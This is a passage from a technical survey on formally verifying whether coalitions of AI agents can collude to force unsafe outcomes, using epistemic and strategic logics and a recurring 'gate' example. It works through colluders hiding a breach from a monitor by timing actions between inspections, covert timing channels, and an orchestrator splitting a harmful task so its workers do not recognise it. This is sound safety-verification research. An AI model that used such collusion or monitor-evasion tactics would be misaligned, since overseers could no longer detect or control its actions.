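*Symmetric Synthesis* (2017) shows that requiring all processes to run the same program can make the problem undecidable even without a fork. Although many AI agents are copies of one model, it is safer for a verifier not to assume that colluding copies follow identical strategies. If no joint strategy reaches the unsafe state, then no joint strategy made of identical programs does either.

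### Agents with separate tool outputs

Suppose one AI agent reads a company's email and another searches the web. Neither sees the results the other receives, so the two form an information fork. The same happens whenever agents divide work by each having their own tools, documents or users, which is usually the reason for having several agents.

An orchestrating agent that receives every tool result of both workers ranks above each of them. The verifier can then determine exactly whether the orchestrator and either worker can together reach an unsafe state, but neither worker ranks above the other. If the workers send the orchestrator only summaries, it does not outrank them, because each worker remembers details that its summary omits. Publishing all tool results to all agents at regular intervals would create a recurring ranking, as in the gate with ten-round cycles.

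Berwanger and colleagues suggest building the ranking into the infrastructure. A router checks each message between agents and blocks any that would leave the agents without a ranking. But it cannot block data that arrives from outside, so separate tool outputs can still break the ranking.

A verifier can also create a ranking in the model without changing the real system. It chooses an order for the colluders and lets each one see everything that those below it see. Seeing more never removes a strategy from a coalition, so if the colluders cannot force the unsafe state in the altered model, they cannot force it in the real system. In the two-bit gate without a channel, suppose the verifier lets R see c as well as b. R now ranks above O, and the exact check shows that O still cannot tell which button is right. This certifies R and O, for whom the pooled check is inconclusive because a pooled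 player knows both bits and can press the right button. The order matters because if the verifier ranks O above R instead, O sees both bits and can open the gate. With three colluders, there are six possible orders, and the verifier needs only one to succeed.

Such a certificate covers fewer hidden channels than a pooled one. A secret message from a lower-ranked member to a higher-ranked one makes no difference, because the higher-ranked member can already work out what the lower one has seen and what it must do under the joint plan. A secret message in the other direction can change the verdict, as it does when R tells O the bit.

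It is not safe to model defenders as seeing more than they do, but Berwanger and colleagues offer a sound alternative. Their method can decide, for any finite model, whether the defenders have a strategy that keeps the system safe and their information ranked after every history. If such a strategy exists, the defenders can prevent the unsafe state, even if the model as a whole has no ranking. Otherwise the question remains open, because they may have a safe strategy that lets the ranking lapse.

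## Systems in which information is broadcast

A system whose colluding agents cannot be ranked by what they know can still belong to a decidable class if agents outside the coalition never tell one colluder something they keep from another. Three classes of systems build on this idea, and they differ in how much agents may hide and from whom.

### Every agent sees every action

Poker players hold private cards but see every move. *Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Imperfect Information and Public Actions*, by Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, defines a class of models in which actions are public in this way. A model has only public actions if, whenever any agent cannot tell state s from state s′ and the joint actions taken in the two states differ, that agent can tell the resulting states apart. The model may have several initial states, and agents may be unsure which is the actual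 one, just as poker players are unsure which cards were dealt to the others.

The simplest way to build such a model is to record the last joint action in each state and let every agent see the record. The basic gate does not qualify even then, because E picks the bit during play and O does not see the choice. It qualifies if E picks the bit before play begins, so that q0 and q1 are both initial states.

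An initial state and a sequence of joint actions determine a history. If an agent cannot tell two histories apart, they must contain the same actions, because the agent would have noticed the first difference. The agent can therefore be unsure only about the initial state. Its information set never contains more histories than there are initial states, and it never grows during play.

The chains that served as a Turing machine's tape cannot grow either, because every agent would see agent 3 leave the corridor. If every state records the last joint action, all histories in a chain contain the same actions, so a chain has no more histories than there are initial states.

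The algorithm represents each agent's strategy as a tree that branches on joint actions. Each node holds a table listing the agent's next action for every initial state. The trees of all coalition members branch in the same places, so one automaton can read the whole joint strategy. For each agent and each pair of initial states, the automaton keeps one bit that records whether the agent still can't tell the two states apart. As long as it can't, its table must give the same action for both.

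The algorithm does not have to remove colluders one by one, so it avoids the extra exponential for each rank. For a fixed number of agents, model checking ATL* with operators for individual, common and distributed knowledge is 2EXPTIME-complete, the same complexity as for ATL* with perfect information. Whenever a coalition can achieve a goal, it can do so with a finite-memory strategy.

When initial states are private, the objective semantics gives a false alarm at q0. A verifier can avoid this by requiring one joint strategy to work from all initial states. Under that requirement, R and O cannot force the gate open. The paper's algorithm for the subjective semantics already requires one strategy to work from every initial state that some coalition member considers possible, so extending it to all initial states is easy. Starting the model earlier would also avoid the false alarm, but it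 would make E's pick a hidden action again.

Despite this verdict, the colluders may still be able to force the unsafe state after some deals but not others. The verifier can look for such cases by also checking each initial state separately under the subjective semantics.

### Open messages with private meanings

When all actions are public, colluders cannot hide that they are communicating, but they can agree in advance on what their messages mean. Belardinelli and colleagues illustrate this with a puzzle about children who may have mud on their foreheads. Each child sees every forehead but its own. At each step, their father can announce either "at least one child is muddy" or "no child is muddy." If he chooses the former at step i exactly when child i is muddy, every child who knows this code learns its own state. An observer without the code hears only these two announcements, some of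 them false.

The paper states the father's goal as a formula about what the children eventually know, and reports that the formula is true. But under the paper's definition of knowledge, a child also considers histories in which the father ignores the code, so the child never learns anything from him. The code does work if the goal is that every child answers correctly, because the father and the children can choose their strategies together.

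Colluders can also begin with a shared secret key and encrypt what they write. The key is part of the initial state, so its length has a fixed limit.

Making messages public does not weaken colluders who want to force an unsafe state, because their strategy must already succeed against anything the outsiders might do, including what they would do if they had read the messages. R and O can therefore force the gate open through a channel that E reads, just as they can through a private one. Publicity matters more when the outsiders are defenders, who may need to read the messages to respond in time.

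When all actions are public, no new secrets can arise during play. An agent can still privately read a file if its content was fixed before the start and everyone sees the agent open it. But the environment cannot secretly choose a new search result and show it to only one agent.

Agents must also see each action in the same round. Belardinelli and colleagues give Twitter as an example that fits poorly, because posts are public but people read them at different times.

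### A limited period of privacy

*Decidable Verification of Multi-agent Systems with Bounded Private Actions* (Belardinelli, Lomuscio and colleagues, 2018) covers systems in which every joint action is public from some round b onwards, so agents can act privately only before then. Each agent's local state has a private part and a record of the last joint action, with a blank in place of each private action.

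The basic gate belongs to this class once its states record the public actions. The only hidden action is E's pick in the first round, so the verifier can evaluate the formula at the original start, before any agent has private information.

The problem stays decidable because only finitely many histories are possible when the private period ends. From then on, these histories act as initial states, and agents can only rule some of them out. Even so, two agents with three actions each can produce about 3.5 billion histories in ten private rounds.

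The paper proves that model checking is decidable for a language much richer than ATL, in which formulas can name strategies and assign them to agents. The complexity is non-elementary, with a tower of exponentials that grows with the length of the formula. *Verification of Broadcasting Multi-Agent Systems against an Epistemic Strategy Logic* (2017) had already reported decidability with non-elementary complexity for a similar language when all actions are public.

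Belardinelli and colleagues note that hidden actions can model collusion. They describe the class as allowing a bounded number of private rounds, but the formal definition also requires all private rounds to come before round b. If an agent may send a single secret message whenever it chooses, it could wait beyond any b, so the system is not in the class. The system would be in the class if the private channel closed after a fixed number of rounds.

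### Broadcast to the coalition

The third class restricts only what outsiders tell the coalition. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems*, by Belardinelli and colleagues, calls a model A-cast, for a coalition A, if it satisfies the following condition for all states s₁ and s₂ and all joint actions α₁ and α₂. Suppose that:

- no member of A can tell s₁ from s₂;
- every member of A takes the same action in α₁ as in α₂;
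- α₁ leads from s₁ to s₁′, and α₂ leads from s₂ to s₂′;
- at least one member of A cannot tell s₁′ from s₂′.

Then no member of A can tell s₁′ from s₂′.

If the members of a coalition cannot tell two situations apart and act the same way in both, then they must all notice any difference that one of them notices afterwards.

The basic gate violates this condition for the coalition of R and O. If s₁ and s₂ are both "start", and E picks 0 in α₁ and 1 in α₂, then R can tell the resulting states q0 and q1 apart but O cannot. The condition would hold if E showed the bit to both R and O or to neither. It always holds for a coalition with one member.

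Members of A may still hide their actions from outsiders and from each other, and may send each other private messages. The paper describes such systems with reactive modules, short programs that each control some variables. A module consists of commands of the form "if this condition holds, assign these values". With *visibility control*, an agent can also decide during play who sees each of its variables. It keeps a copy of the variable for every other agent, and each copy holds either the true value or a mark meaning "undefined".

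The program has an information fork for A if some outsider's command leaves a variable visible to one member of A but not to another. In the gate, E causes a fork by giving R a copy of b while O's copy stays undefined. According to Belardinelli and colleagues in an earlier version of the paper, forks in the initial states are harmless, so the members may start with different secrets.

### Why first and last states are enough

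If all members of an A-cast coalition recognise the starting state, each member knows the joint plan and notices whatever the others notice of the outsiders' behaviour. Each can therefore work out what every other member has seen and done, including any private messages between them. If the members start with different secrets, they may stay unsure about each other's, but outsiders should not be able to add new differences in what the members know.

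Belardinelli and colleagues capture this in a property called *strategic distributed knowledge*. It applies to any two histories that have the same first state and the same last state and are allowed by the same joint uniform strategy of A. The property requires that if a common-knowledge chain connects two such histories, no member of A can tell them apart.

A uniform strategy must then prescribe the same actions after both histories, so an algorithm doesn't have to remember how they differed in between. It can replace the unlimited histories with pairs of states and solve a finite game:

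1. A position in the game is a set of pairs, each giving the first and last state of a possible history. A flag on each pair records whether the unsafe state has already occurred.
2. The coalition chooses an action for every member at every pair. A member must choose the same action at two pairs if their first states look alike to it and their last states do too.
3. The opponent chooses the outsiders' actions, which determines the new last states. The algorithm groups the new pairs by common-knowledge chains, and the opponent selects one group as the next position.
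4. The coalition wins if it reaches a position in which every pair has its flag set.

Ignoring the flags, a model with n states has at most n² pairs and therefore at most 2^(n²) sets of pairs. For the five-state gate, this bound is about 34 million. With "start" as the only initial state, there are five pairs and 32 sets.

Solving the game for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe takes time exponential in the number of states. Model checking ATL* formulas is 2EXPTIME-complete on models that list their states explicitly, if every coalition in the formula has strategic distributed knowledge. A program in reactive modules can describe exponentially many states, which adds another exponential to the running time. The paper gives a 3EXPTIME algorithm for modules without forks.

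A verifier can also run the finite game on a model that lacks strategic distributed knowledge, but then only a win for the coalition is reliable. If the coalition wins, the real agents have a winning strategy too, whereas after a loss they may still have one that relies on details the game discards. The game can therefore prove in any finite model that a team of defenders can keep the system safe. Proving that colluders cannot force an unsafe state depends on a loss, so the game can do this only in models with strategic distributed knowledge.

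### When members start with different secrets

The paper states that every A-cast coalition has strategic distributed knowledge. This is true if all the coalition's members recognise the starting state, but it can fail if they begin with different secrets, as a new version of the gate shows.

R begins with a bit b and O with a bit c. E then picks a bit m, which appears on R's screen. O's screen also shows m, unless b and c are both 1, in which case it shows the opposite bit. After one round both screens go blank, and R and O each press 0 or 1 at the same time. If b and c are both 1, the gate opens when the presses differ. Otherwise it opens when they match.

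This model is A-cast for R and O, because for any given b and c, changing m changes both screens. R and O can always open the gate by each pressing the number they saw.

The finite game misses this strategy. The following chain connects two histories with the same b and c but different values of m:

| Step | b | c | m | R's screen | O's screen | Who cannot tell this from the next row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
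| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | R |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | O |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | R |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | O |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

Once the screens are blank, the first and last histories have the same first state and the same last state, so the game doesn't distinguish them. R's press can then depend only on b, and O's only on c. No such plan opens the gate for all four combinations of b and c, because if the presses match in the three cases where they must match, they also match in the fourth, where they must differ. If one plan has to work for every b and c, the game therefore wrongly implies that R and O cannot force the gate open.

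The stricter condition on reactive modules excludes this example. Without forks, both members see the same variables of every outsider, with the same values. E would need a separate variable for each screen, which would be a fork. Therefore, if members start with different secrets, a verifier should check for forks in the program instead of relying on the A-cast condition alone.

### Broadcasting, ranking and pooling

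The broadcast classes and the ranked classes overlap, but neither contains the other. The table compares five versions of the gate for the coalition of R and O, assuming that the states record all public actions:

| Version | Ranked | Only public actions | Private only for a limited time | A-cast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E picks a bit and shows it to R | yes | no | yes | no |
| E picks a bit and shows it to neither | yes | no | yes | yes |
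| R and O hold one secret bit each before play begins | no | yes | yes | yes |
| E deals R and O one new secret bit each every ten rounds, and both see both bits at the end of each cycle | at intervals | no | no | no |
| R and O keep private notes, and E posts a new bit every round where both can read it | no | no | no | yes |

The last version resembles the broadcast systems that van der Meyden and Wilke studied in 2005. In those systems, each agent has a private state that only its own actions change, and all agents make the same observations of the environment. Belardinelli and colleagues show that such systems are A-cast.

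They also argue that every system with only public actions is A-cast, but the definition of public actions doesn't guarantee this. Suppose a file contains a bit that neither R nor O knows. Everyone sees R open the file, but only R reads the bit. All actions are public, yet R learns something that O does not, so the A-cast condition fails. The system still has strategic distributed knowledge if its states record every action, since two histories with the same first state and the same actions are identical. The finite game therefore gives the right answer here too.

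If every member of an A-cast coalition knows which state the system started in, the coalition can do exactly as much as the pooled player, because each member can work out what the others have seen. The pooled check is then exact, so if the pooled player can force the unsafe state, the coalition can too.

The A-cast class can settle some cases that pooling cannot when members start with different secrets. If R and O each begin with half of a password and have no channel between them, the pooled check is inconclusive, but the finite game keeps the halves separate and shows that R and O cannot force open a gate that needs the whole password. The certificate would not hold if they had a hidden channel.

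### Shared logs, message boards and private prompts

A group of AI agents has only public actions if a shared log records everything they and their environment do, and every agent reads each new entry in the same round. The agents may have different system prompts, provided these count as part of the initial state. Belardinelli and colleagues name a similar application, blackboard systems, in which agents read from and write to a public database.

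A common message board is less demanding, because agents may keep private notes as long as all new information from users, tools and other outsiders appears on the board. This arrangement satisfies the A-cast condition for every coalition.

A private prompt or tool result that arrives during play breaks the A-cast condition for any coalition that contains its recipient and at least one agent that doesn't see it. If either can arrive at any time, the system also falls outside the class with bounded private actions. Agents with separate tools therefore usually fall outside all three classes. Posting every tool result on the board would bring them back into the A-cast class.

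Broadcasting can make a system easier to verify but also more dangerous. If E posts its bit on the board, the gate satisfies the A-cast condition, but O can now open it without R's help. Hiding the bit from both agents also satisfies the condition and keeps the gate safe. Designers should therefore consider withholding a piece of information from all possible colluders before sharing it with all of them.

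A verifier can also add broadcasting to the model without changing the real system. In the altered model, every member of a given coalition sees whatever an outsider shows to any member. A certificate for this model also covers the real system, as it does when a verifier adds a ranking. Members can keep their initial secrets from one another, which makes this check more precise than one that pools all their information. If they have no initial secrets, the two checks give the same result.

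### Checking every coalition of a given size

The decidability theorem requires strategic distributed knowledge for every coalition in the formula. Belardinelli and colleagues state in the earlier version that an A-cast system also satisfies the condition for every smaller coalition, but private messages between members of A can make this false. Suppose A consists of R, O and a third agent T, and T can privately message R. T is outside the coalition of R and O and can tell R something without telling O.

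This is harmless if only R, O and T can collude, because checking all three together under the objective semantics also covers every pair.

If any three of twenty agents might collude and agent T can send agent R a private message, then every other agent belongs to at least one coalition of three that includes R but not T. Each of these coalitions has a fork. To avoid forks in all 1,140 coalitions of three, every message between agents would have to reach all the others. This would rule out the private channels that the A-cast class permits within a single coalition. Altering the model separately for each coalition would allow the design to keep these channels, but could cause false alarms.

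For preventability, the defenders must satisfy the condition, so whatever a colluder or the environment reveals to one defender must reach all of them. Adding this broadcast to the model but not to the real system would be unsafe, because the model would overestimate what the defenders can do.

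## Which forms of collusion and information sharing the logic can express

The formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe means that the agents in A can together force an unsafe state. It does not cover agents that pass on a secret, or that collude only because each of them benefits. ATL can express several other kinds of collusion, and an algorithm can check for them on the classes described so far. Still others need a richer language, for which decidability is harder to obtain.

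### Attacks that neither agent can carry out alone

In the gate with a channel, R and O can open the gate together, but neither can do it alone:

⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F open ∧ ¬⟨⟨R⟩⟩F open ∧ ¬⟨⟨O⟩⟩F open

For a larger coalition, the corresponding formula requires that the whole coalition can force the unsafe state but cannot if any one member drops out. Under the objective semantics, this also means that no smaller coalition can force it, so a coalition of ten needs eleven checks. Ranked coalitions pose no difficulty. In an A-cast system, a smaller coalition may fall outside the decidable class, but a single agent never does, so the formula for a pair is always decidable.

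Two agents may need each other for reasons that have nothing to do with information. A safe with two keyholes takes two people even if both know everything. To find out whether messages make the difference, let "quiet" hold until R sends its first message:

⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F open ∧ ¬⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩(quiet U open)

This formula means that R and O can force the gate open, but not if R stays silent until it opens. The formula is true in the gate with a channel, so closing the channel would remove the attack. It has no nested coalition operators and is no harder to check than ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F open.

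### Learning a secret

Logicians write K_O φ for "O knows φ", which here takes into account everything O has observed so far. Let "waiting" hold until O presses a button. An obvious formula for R leaking the bit to O is then:

⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F(waiting ∧ (K_O(b = 0) ∨ K_O(b = 1)))

This formula is false even in the gate with a channel. When O reads the message 0, it cannot rule out histories where b = 1 and R sent 0, because the model lets R send either message. The muddy children example had the same problem. A verifier that used the formula to certify that b stays secret would miss the leak, even though O can follow the joint plan and press the right button every time.

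It is safer to test what O can do with the secret. The modeller gives O an extra action, usable once, that declares the value of b, and lets "correct" hold if the declaration is right. The formula ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F correct is true exactly when some joint plan lets O state the bit reliably. In the gate, pressing a button already serves as a declaration. For a longer secret, the verifier can test any part separately, such as whether O can state the first bit. The formula contains no knowledge operator, so every method for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F unsafe, including the pooled check, also applies to it.

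The knowledge operator gives the right answer when the sender follows a fixed program, because the model then contains only the histories that the program allows. For example, if R always sends the true bit, O knows b as soon as it reads the message.

### Succeeding without a monitor's knowledge

Suppose that a monitor M watches the system, and let "breached" hold from the moment the unsafe state first occurs. The colluders can succeed without M ever finding out if this formula is true:

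⟨⟨A⟩⟩(F breached ∧ G ¬K_M breached)

For example, suppose the gate shuts itself one round after opening, and M inspects it every second round but cannot see the buttons. R and O can use the channel to time the press so that the gate is open only between inspections. M then never knows about the breach, because everything it has seen is compatible with the gate having stayed shut.

The knowledge operator is conservative here. A monitor that knew the colluders' plan could work out when the gate was open, but the operator treats M as not knowing the plan. It therefore overestimates how much the colluders can hide, so a certificate that they cannot escape M also holds for a better-informed monitor. The certificate may be hard to obtain, though, because M does not count as knowing about a breach if even one innocent explanation remains possible, however strong the evidence.

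A verifier can remove the knowledge operator from this formula by adding M's knowledge set to each state of the model. An ordinary label on each state can then record whether M knows about the breach. The colluders do not see the added set, so their views stay the same. If they had a ranking before, they still have one, and the earlier algorithms apply. The new model may be exponentially larger.

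This works only because the operator does not account for what an agent could infer from the plan. Belardinelli and colleagues cite a result by van der Meyden and Wilke that when a specification mentions knowledge, it is undecidable whether the agents have programs that satisfy it, even in ranked systems with two or more agents. The problem becomes decidable if knowledge occurs only positively in the specification, which can then require that O finds out but not that M never finds out.

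Often it matters only whether M finds out in time. Let "attack" hold once the colluders have taken some step that should alert a monitor, such as sending a forbidden message:

⟨⟨A⟩⟩((¬K_M attack) U unsafe)

This means that the colluders can reach the unsafe state before M knows that an attack has begun. The property can be expressed in the logic of Dima, Enea and Guelev, whose algorithm works on every finite model if the colluders pool their observations. Pooling strengthens the colluders and leaves M's view unchanged, so a negative verdict is again a valid certificate that they cannot do this, whether or not they actually pool.

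Colluders may also want to keep one of their members ignorant. In an example by Belardinelli and colleagues, agent a controls a variable v₁ and agent b controls v₂, which b can show to a or hide. The formula ⟨⟨a, b⟩⟩X(v₁ ∧ ¬K_a v₂) requires a to make v₁ true without learning that v₂ is true, so b has to hide v₂ from a if it is true. An orchestrating agent similarly keeps its workers ignorant when it splits a harmful task so that none of them recognises it.

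### Help that gives no lasting power

One agent can also let another use its abilities once. An agent with access to a payment system might let another make one payment without sharing the password. Belardinelli and colleagues study this pattern in terrorist fraud, the attack on identity checks mentioned earlier.

A distance-bounding protocol checks that a prover P is who they claim to be and is nearby. A verifier V sends P rapid challenges and times the answers, which arrive too late if P is far away. In terrorist fraud, a distant P helps an attacker near V pass as P. Handing over an identity card does not count as terrorist fraud, because the attacker could then impersonate P forever.

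No protocol can stop P from giving away its own secrets, so designers rely on deterrence. A protocol resists terrorist fraud if any help that lets an attacker pass one check also lets the attacker impersonate P later.

In an earlier version of the paper, Belardinelli and colleagues analyse a protocol by Hancke and Kuhn that lacks this deterrent. In each session, P and V derive two new bit strings from their shared long-term key. The right answer to the i-th challenge is the i-th bit of one string if the challenge is 0, and of the other if it is 1. P can send both strings to the attacker before the timed part begins. The attacker can then answer every challenge immediately, but learns nothing about the long-term key and cannot pass the next session.

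SPADE, which Bultel and colleagues published in 2016, has the deterrent built in. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. P picks a random session key N, signs it, encrypts it so that only V can read it, and sends the result, e.
2. V decrypts e, checks the signature and replies with two random strings, one of which is m. From the other string and N, both sides compute a further string, a.
3. V sends one-bit challenges and times the answers. The right answer to the i-th challenge is aᵢ if the challenge is 0, and aᵢ XOR Nᵢ XOR mᵢ if it is 1.
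4. V accepts if all answers are correct and arrive in time.

An attacker needs both possible answers at each position to be ready for every challenge. The XOR of the two answers is Nᵢ XOR mᵢ. Since m is public, the attacker can compute the whole session key from the table of answers.

P might try to avoid this by withholding a few answers and leaving the attacker to guess them. The protocol therefore contains a deliberate weakness. V reveals N to anyone who resends e with a string that differs from N in at most t positions. With e and N, the attacker can pass as P from then on.

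### Checking the formula for terrorist fraud

The model of Belardinelli and colleagues has three agents, P, V and the attacker Adv, and runs through n sessions. P colludes in one session, d. The model leaves out most of the cryptography, represents distance by a yes-or-no variable and replaces the many one-bit challenges with a single exchange. P can leak either the session key or the table of answers. Adv stores the key in its own variable, so it still has the key when a nested operator starts a new game from the current state.

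The paper defines an attack in words: P and Adv can get Adv accepted as P, after which no strategy of Adv alone gets it accepted again without P's help. Let "helped" mean that Adv has passed session d as the distant P with P's help, and "alone" that it has passed a later session without help. The definition then corresponds to this formula:

⟨⟨P, Adv⟩⟩F(helped ∧ ¬⟨⟨Adv⟩⟩F alone)

The paper prints a different one:

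⟨⟨P, Adv⟩⟩F(helped ∧ ⟨⟨Adv⟩⟩G ¬alone)

The second half of the printed formula requires only that Adv has some strategy under which it never passes alone. Adv always has one, since it can stop trying. The printed formula is therefore true even if P hands over its key permanently, and checking it would report an attack on SPADE.

A version of the gate shows the difference. Suppose that the gate shuts after each opening, E then picks a new bit, and a wrong press still locks the gate for good. R can help O with the first opening in one of two ways:

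| Help that R can give | After the first opening, O has no strategy to open the gate again alone (definition in words) | After the first opening, O has a strategy never to open it alone (printed formula) |
|---|---|---|
| the current bit, once | true | true |
| permanent access to R's screen | false | true |

Only the single bit gives help without lasting power, and only the definition in words distinguishes the two cases. The paper's explanation of the printed formula gives yet another condition, that Adv alone can always impersonate P afterwards, which is close to what makes a protocol resistant.

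The propositions need repair as well:

- The paper defines "helped" as an implication: if P is distant and colludes in session d, then session d succeeds. This is true whenever P is nearby, as it is in one of the model's own initial states. The definition should require all three facts to hold.
- "Alone" requires success in every later session, although the text describes success in one.
- "Alone" also requires P to be distant. The inner operator treats P as an opponent of Adv, so if P can move, it can make "alone" false by coming closer. The model should keep P at a distance in later sessions.

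The earlier version's formula has the right inner condition, that Adv cannot force a later success. But it links this condition to the successful collusion by an implication, so the formula is also true if P and Adv can never get past V.

Under the objective semantics, an attacker without the key could count as able to pass later checks if one of its available actions happens to be the right guess, as with O at q0. The formula would then be false, and the verifier would miss a real fraud. The subjective semantics, which Belardinelli and colleagues use, avoids this error.

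With these corrections, the formula should be true of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol and false of SPADE. It mentions only the coalitions {P, Adv} and {Adv}. V shows its challenges to both P and Adv, so the program has no information fork for either coalition, and model checking is decidable. The earlier version of the paper proves that model checking plain ATL formulas like this one is 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the program. Belardinelli and colleagues worked out the model by hand and left the implementation to future work.

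### Collusion sustained by incentives

ATL assumes that the members of a coalition keep to their joint plan even if one of them would do better by breaking it. Suppose that R wants the gate open and O wants it shut. With the channel, ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F open is still true, although O has no reason to press the button. Economists describe collusion that needs no such commitment as a Nash equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. For example, two sellers may keep their prices high because each expects the other to retaliate against a price cut.

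ATL cannot express this, because every new coalition operator makes all agents drop their earlier strategies. To test whether one agent gains by deviating, a formula has to hold the others to theirs. Berthon and colleagues study an extension that does so, *ATL with strategy context*. Agents keep their strategies until the formula assigns them new ones or releases them. If ⟨·A·⟩ is the new coalition operator and g_a is agent a's goal, the following formula describes an equilibrium that leads to the unsafe state:

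⟨·all agents·⟩(F unsafe ∧ for every agent a: (D_a → g_a))

D_a means that some run achieves g_a while every agent except a keeps to its strategy. So if an agent could achieve its goal by deviating, it already achieves that goal under the plan.

Unforceability and the absence of such an equilibrium are independent. When O wants the gate shut, R and O can force it open, but no equilibrium opens it, because O could reach its goal by never pressing. Now suppose there is no channel, R and O both want the gate open, and E does not care. R and O cannot force the gate open, yet "E picks 0 and O presses 0" is an equilibrium that opens it. A certificate that R and O cannot force the unsafe state therefore does not exclude this kind of collusion, but a proof that the state is unreachable does.

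The usual algorithm for nested formulas, which labels each state with the coalitions that can win from there, no longer works because whether a formula holds also depends on the strategies in force, and there are infinitely many of those. Berthon and colleagues instead treat a strategy as a labelling of the tree of all histories, where each label gives the agent's next action. "There is a strategy" becomes "there is a labelling that is the same at any two histories the agent cannot tell apart". They prove that model checking is decidable for *hierarchical instances*, in which the members of each coalition can be ranked by what they see, and agents in an inner operator see at least as much as those in the operators around it. An automaton can then remove the best-informed agents first, as it does for a ranked coalition.

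This condition affects how to write the equilibrium formula. It is natural to express that O could gain by deviating as ⟨·O·⟩g_O, placed inside the operator for all agents. But then R must see no more than O, and the same test for R requires the reverse, so all agents would need identical views. D_a avoids the problem because it requires only that a run exists. This is enough because, once the strategies of all the others are fixed, agent a can bring about any remaining run by memorising its own actions, whatever it sees. The formula is then a hierarchical instance whenever all agents, including the environment, can be ranked by what they see.

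Strategy logic, which refers to strategies by name and is covered by some of the broadcast results, is another way to describe equilibria. *The Impact of Strategies and Information in Model Checking for Multi-Agent Systems* (2023) reports that, like ATL, it is undecidable for agents with partial views and perfect recall. *Strategy Logic with Imperfect Information* shows that hierarchical instances are decidable, with non-elementary complexity, as in the broadcast classes.

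In both logics, a goal is either achieved or not. To represent a seller that prefers higher profits, the modeller has to choose a threshold, such as "profit stays above ten".

### Leaks that appear only when runs are compared

Security engineers often define a leak by comparing runs. If two runs differ only in a secret and an outsider sees different outputs, the outputs reveal something about the secret. No single run shows this. A property of this kind, which relates several runs, is a *hyperproperty*, and HyperLTL is a logic for stating such properties. Beutner and Finkbeiner give the following example, where l is the public input, o the public output, and π₁ and π₂ stand for runs:

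∀π₁ ∀π₂ (G(l in π₁ ↔ l in π₂) → G(o in π₁ ↔ o in π₂))

*Observational determinism* requires that any two runs with the same public input have the same public output. A verifier can check it by running two copies of the system side by side and searching for a point where the outputs differ even though the inputs have matched so far.

Observational determinism also rejects systems whose output varies for harmless reasons. *Generalized noninterference*, which Winter and Zimmermann use as an example, is more permissive. It requires that for any two runs there is a third with the public part of the first and the secret inputs of the second. Someone who sees only the public part can therefore never rule out any secret input.

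Generalized noninterference is too permissive for colluders, as the gate with a channel shows. In that example, b is the secret and the message on O's screen is the public output. Observational determinism fails because the message can differ between runs. Generalized noninterference holds because R can send either message whichever bit E picked, yet R and O can agree that R will send b. If the model fixes R's program as "always send b", generalized noninterference correctly fails too. It therefore suits testing for leaks from known programs, while ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F correct also covers agents that choose their own conventions.

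Model checking HyperLTL is decidable for every finite system because its formulas quantify over runs instead of strategies. The complexity depends on how often "for all runs" and "there is a run" alternate. Observational determinism has no alternation and takes little computation to check. With k alternations, the complexity is a tower of k exponentials.

Statements about what one agent knows of another's knowledge need more quantifier alternations. Beutner and Finkbeiner give the example that on some run, agent i knows that agent j does not know whether ψ holds. Here i could be a colluder and j a monitor. The formula begins "there is a run such that for all runs there are two runs", because for every run that looks the same to i as the first, there must be two runs that look the same to j as that one, one where ψ holds and one where it does not.

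Beutner and Finkbeiner (2025) avoid some of the computation by using the game with ranked players described earlier. If a player could also see the runs that come after its own in the formula, it could adapt its run to them, and the verifier might accept a false property. A winning strategy also serves as a certificate that others can check easily.

Winter and Zimmermann (2025) give an example of a true property for which this game has no winning strategy: the second run must start with p exactly if p occurs anywhere in the first. The player building the second run must choose at the first step whether to start with p, and the opponent can then continue the first run so that the choice is wrong. They fix this by making the opponent announce in advance whether p will occur, and lose if the announcement is false. They prove that for every formula, finitely many such announcements make the method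 complete. The announcements must not reveal anything about runs that a player is not supposed to see, and ensuring this reintroduces some of the computationally demanding automata operations that the game was meant to avoid.

### Chances of success

Probabilistic ATL (PATL) can also express success by luck, because it adds a probability threshold to the coalition operator. The formula ⟨⟨O⟩⟩^{≥1/2} F open means that O has a strategy that opens the gate with probability at least 1/2 whatever the others do. This is true when the gate has one secret bit, because O can guess it by flipping a coin, but false when the gate has thirty. Probability thresholds are often more useful for certification, since designers may accept a risk of one in a billion but not one in two.

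Probability thresholds make the problem much harder when agents have partial views. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that PATL is undecidable for agents with unlimited memory, and limits their memory instead. *Strategic Abilities of Forgetful Agents in Stochastic Environments* (2023) credits Huang, Su and Zhang (2012) with showing that the richer PATL* is undecidable even if every coalition has a single member. Treating the coalition as one pooled player therefore does not help here, although it makes guaranteed success decidable in every finite model.

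In the simplest case, an agent sees nothing and can only follow a fixed sequence of actions. Deciding whether some sequence succeeds with a probability above a given threshold is the emptiness problem for probabilistic automata, which is undecidable. Requiring success with probability 1 makes the problem easier, and the single-player algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues solves it.

A verifier can still calculate an upper bound by assuming the coalition sees the whole state, since algorithms exist for PATL with perfect information. If that coalition's probability of success is below the threshold, so is the real coalition's. The bound can be very loose. When the coalition is O alone and the secret has thirty bits, the bound is 1, although the true probability is less than one in a billion.

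### Intent and missing channels

No formula in these logics distinguishes an agent that means to cause harm from one that causes it by accident. If O presses the right button because of a bug, the run is the same as if O had conspired with R. This helps when certifying that a group cannot force an unsafe state, because the certificate holds whatever the agents want. But a designer cannot use such a formula to decide whether agents that caused damage were colluding.

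A formula also cannot refer to a channel that the model lacks. If R can signal to O through the timing of its requests and the model ignores timing, ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F open may be false in the model but true in reality. The pooled check covers missing channels between members of the coalition, but not a missing action, such as a second way to open the gate.

### Formulas, classes and costs

The table lists the main properties for agents with perfect recall. Costs refer to the number of states unless the table gives another measure.

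| Property | Formula | Where it is decidable | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| R and O can do together what neither can do alone | ⟨⟨R, O⟩⟩F unsafe ∧ ¬⟨⟨R⟩⟩F unsafe ∧ ¬⟨⟨O⟩⟩F unsafe | ranked pairs; A-cast systems whose start both agents recognise | doubly exponential; exponential |
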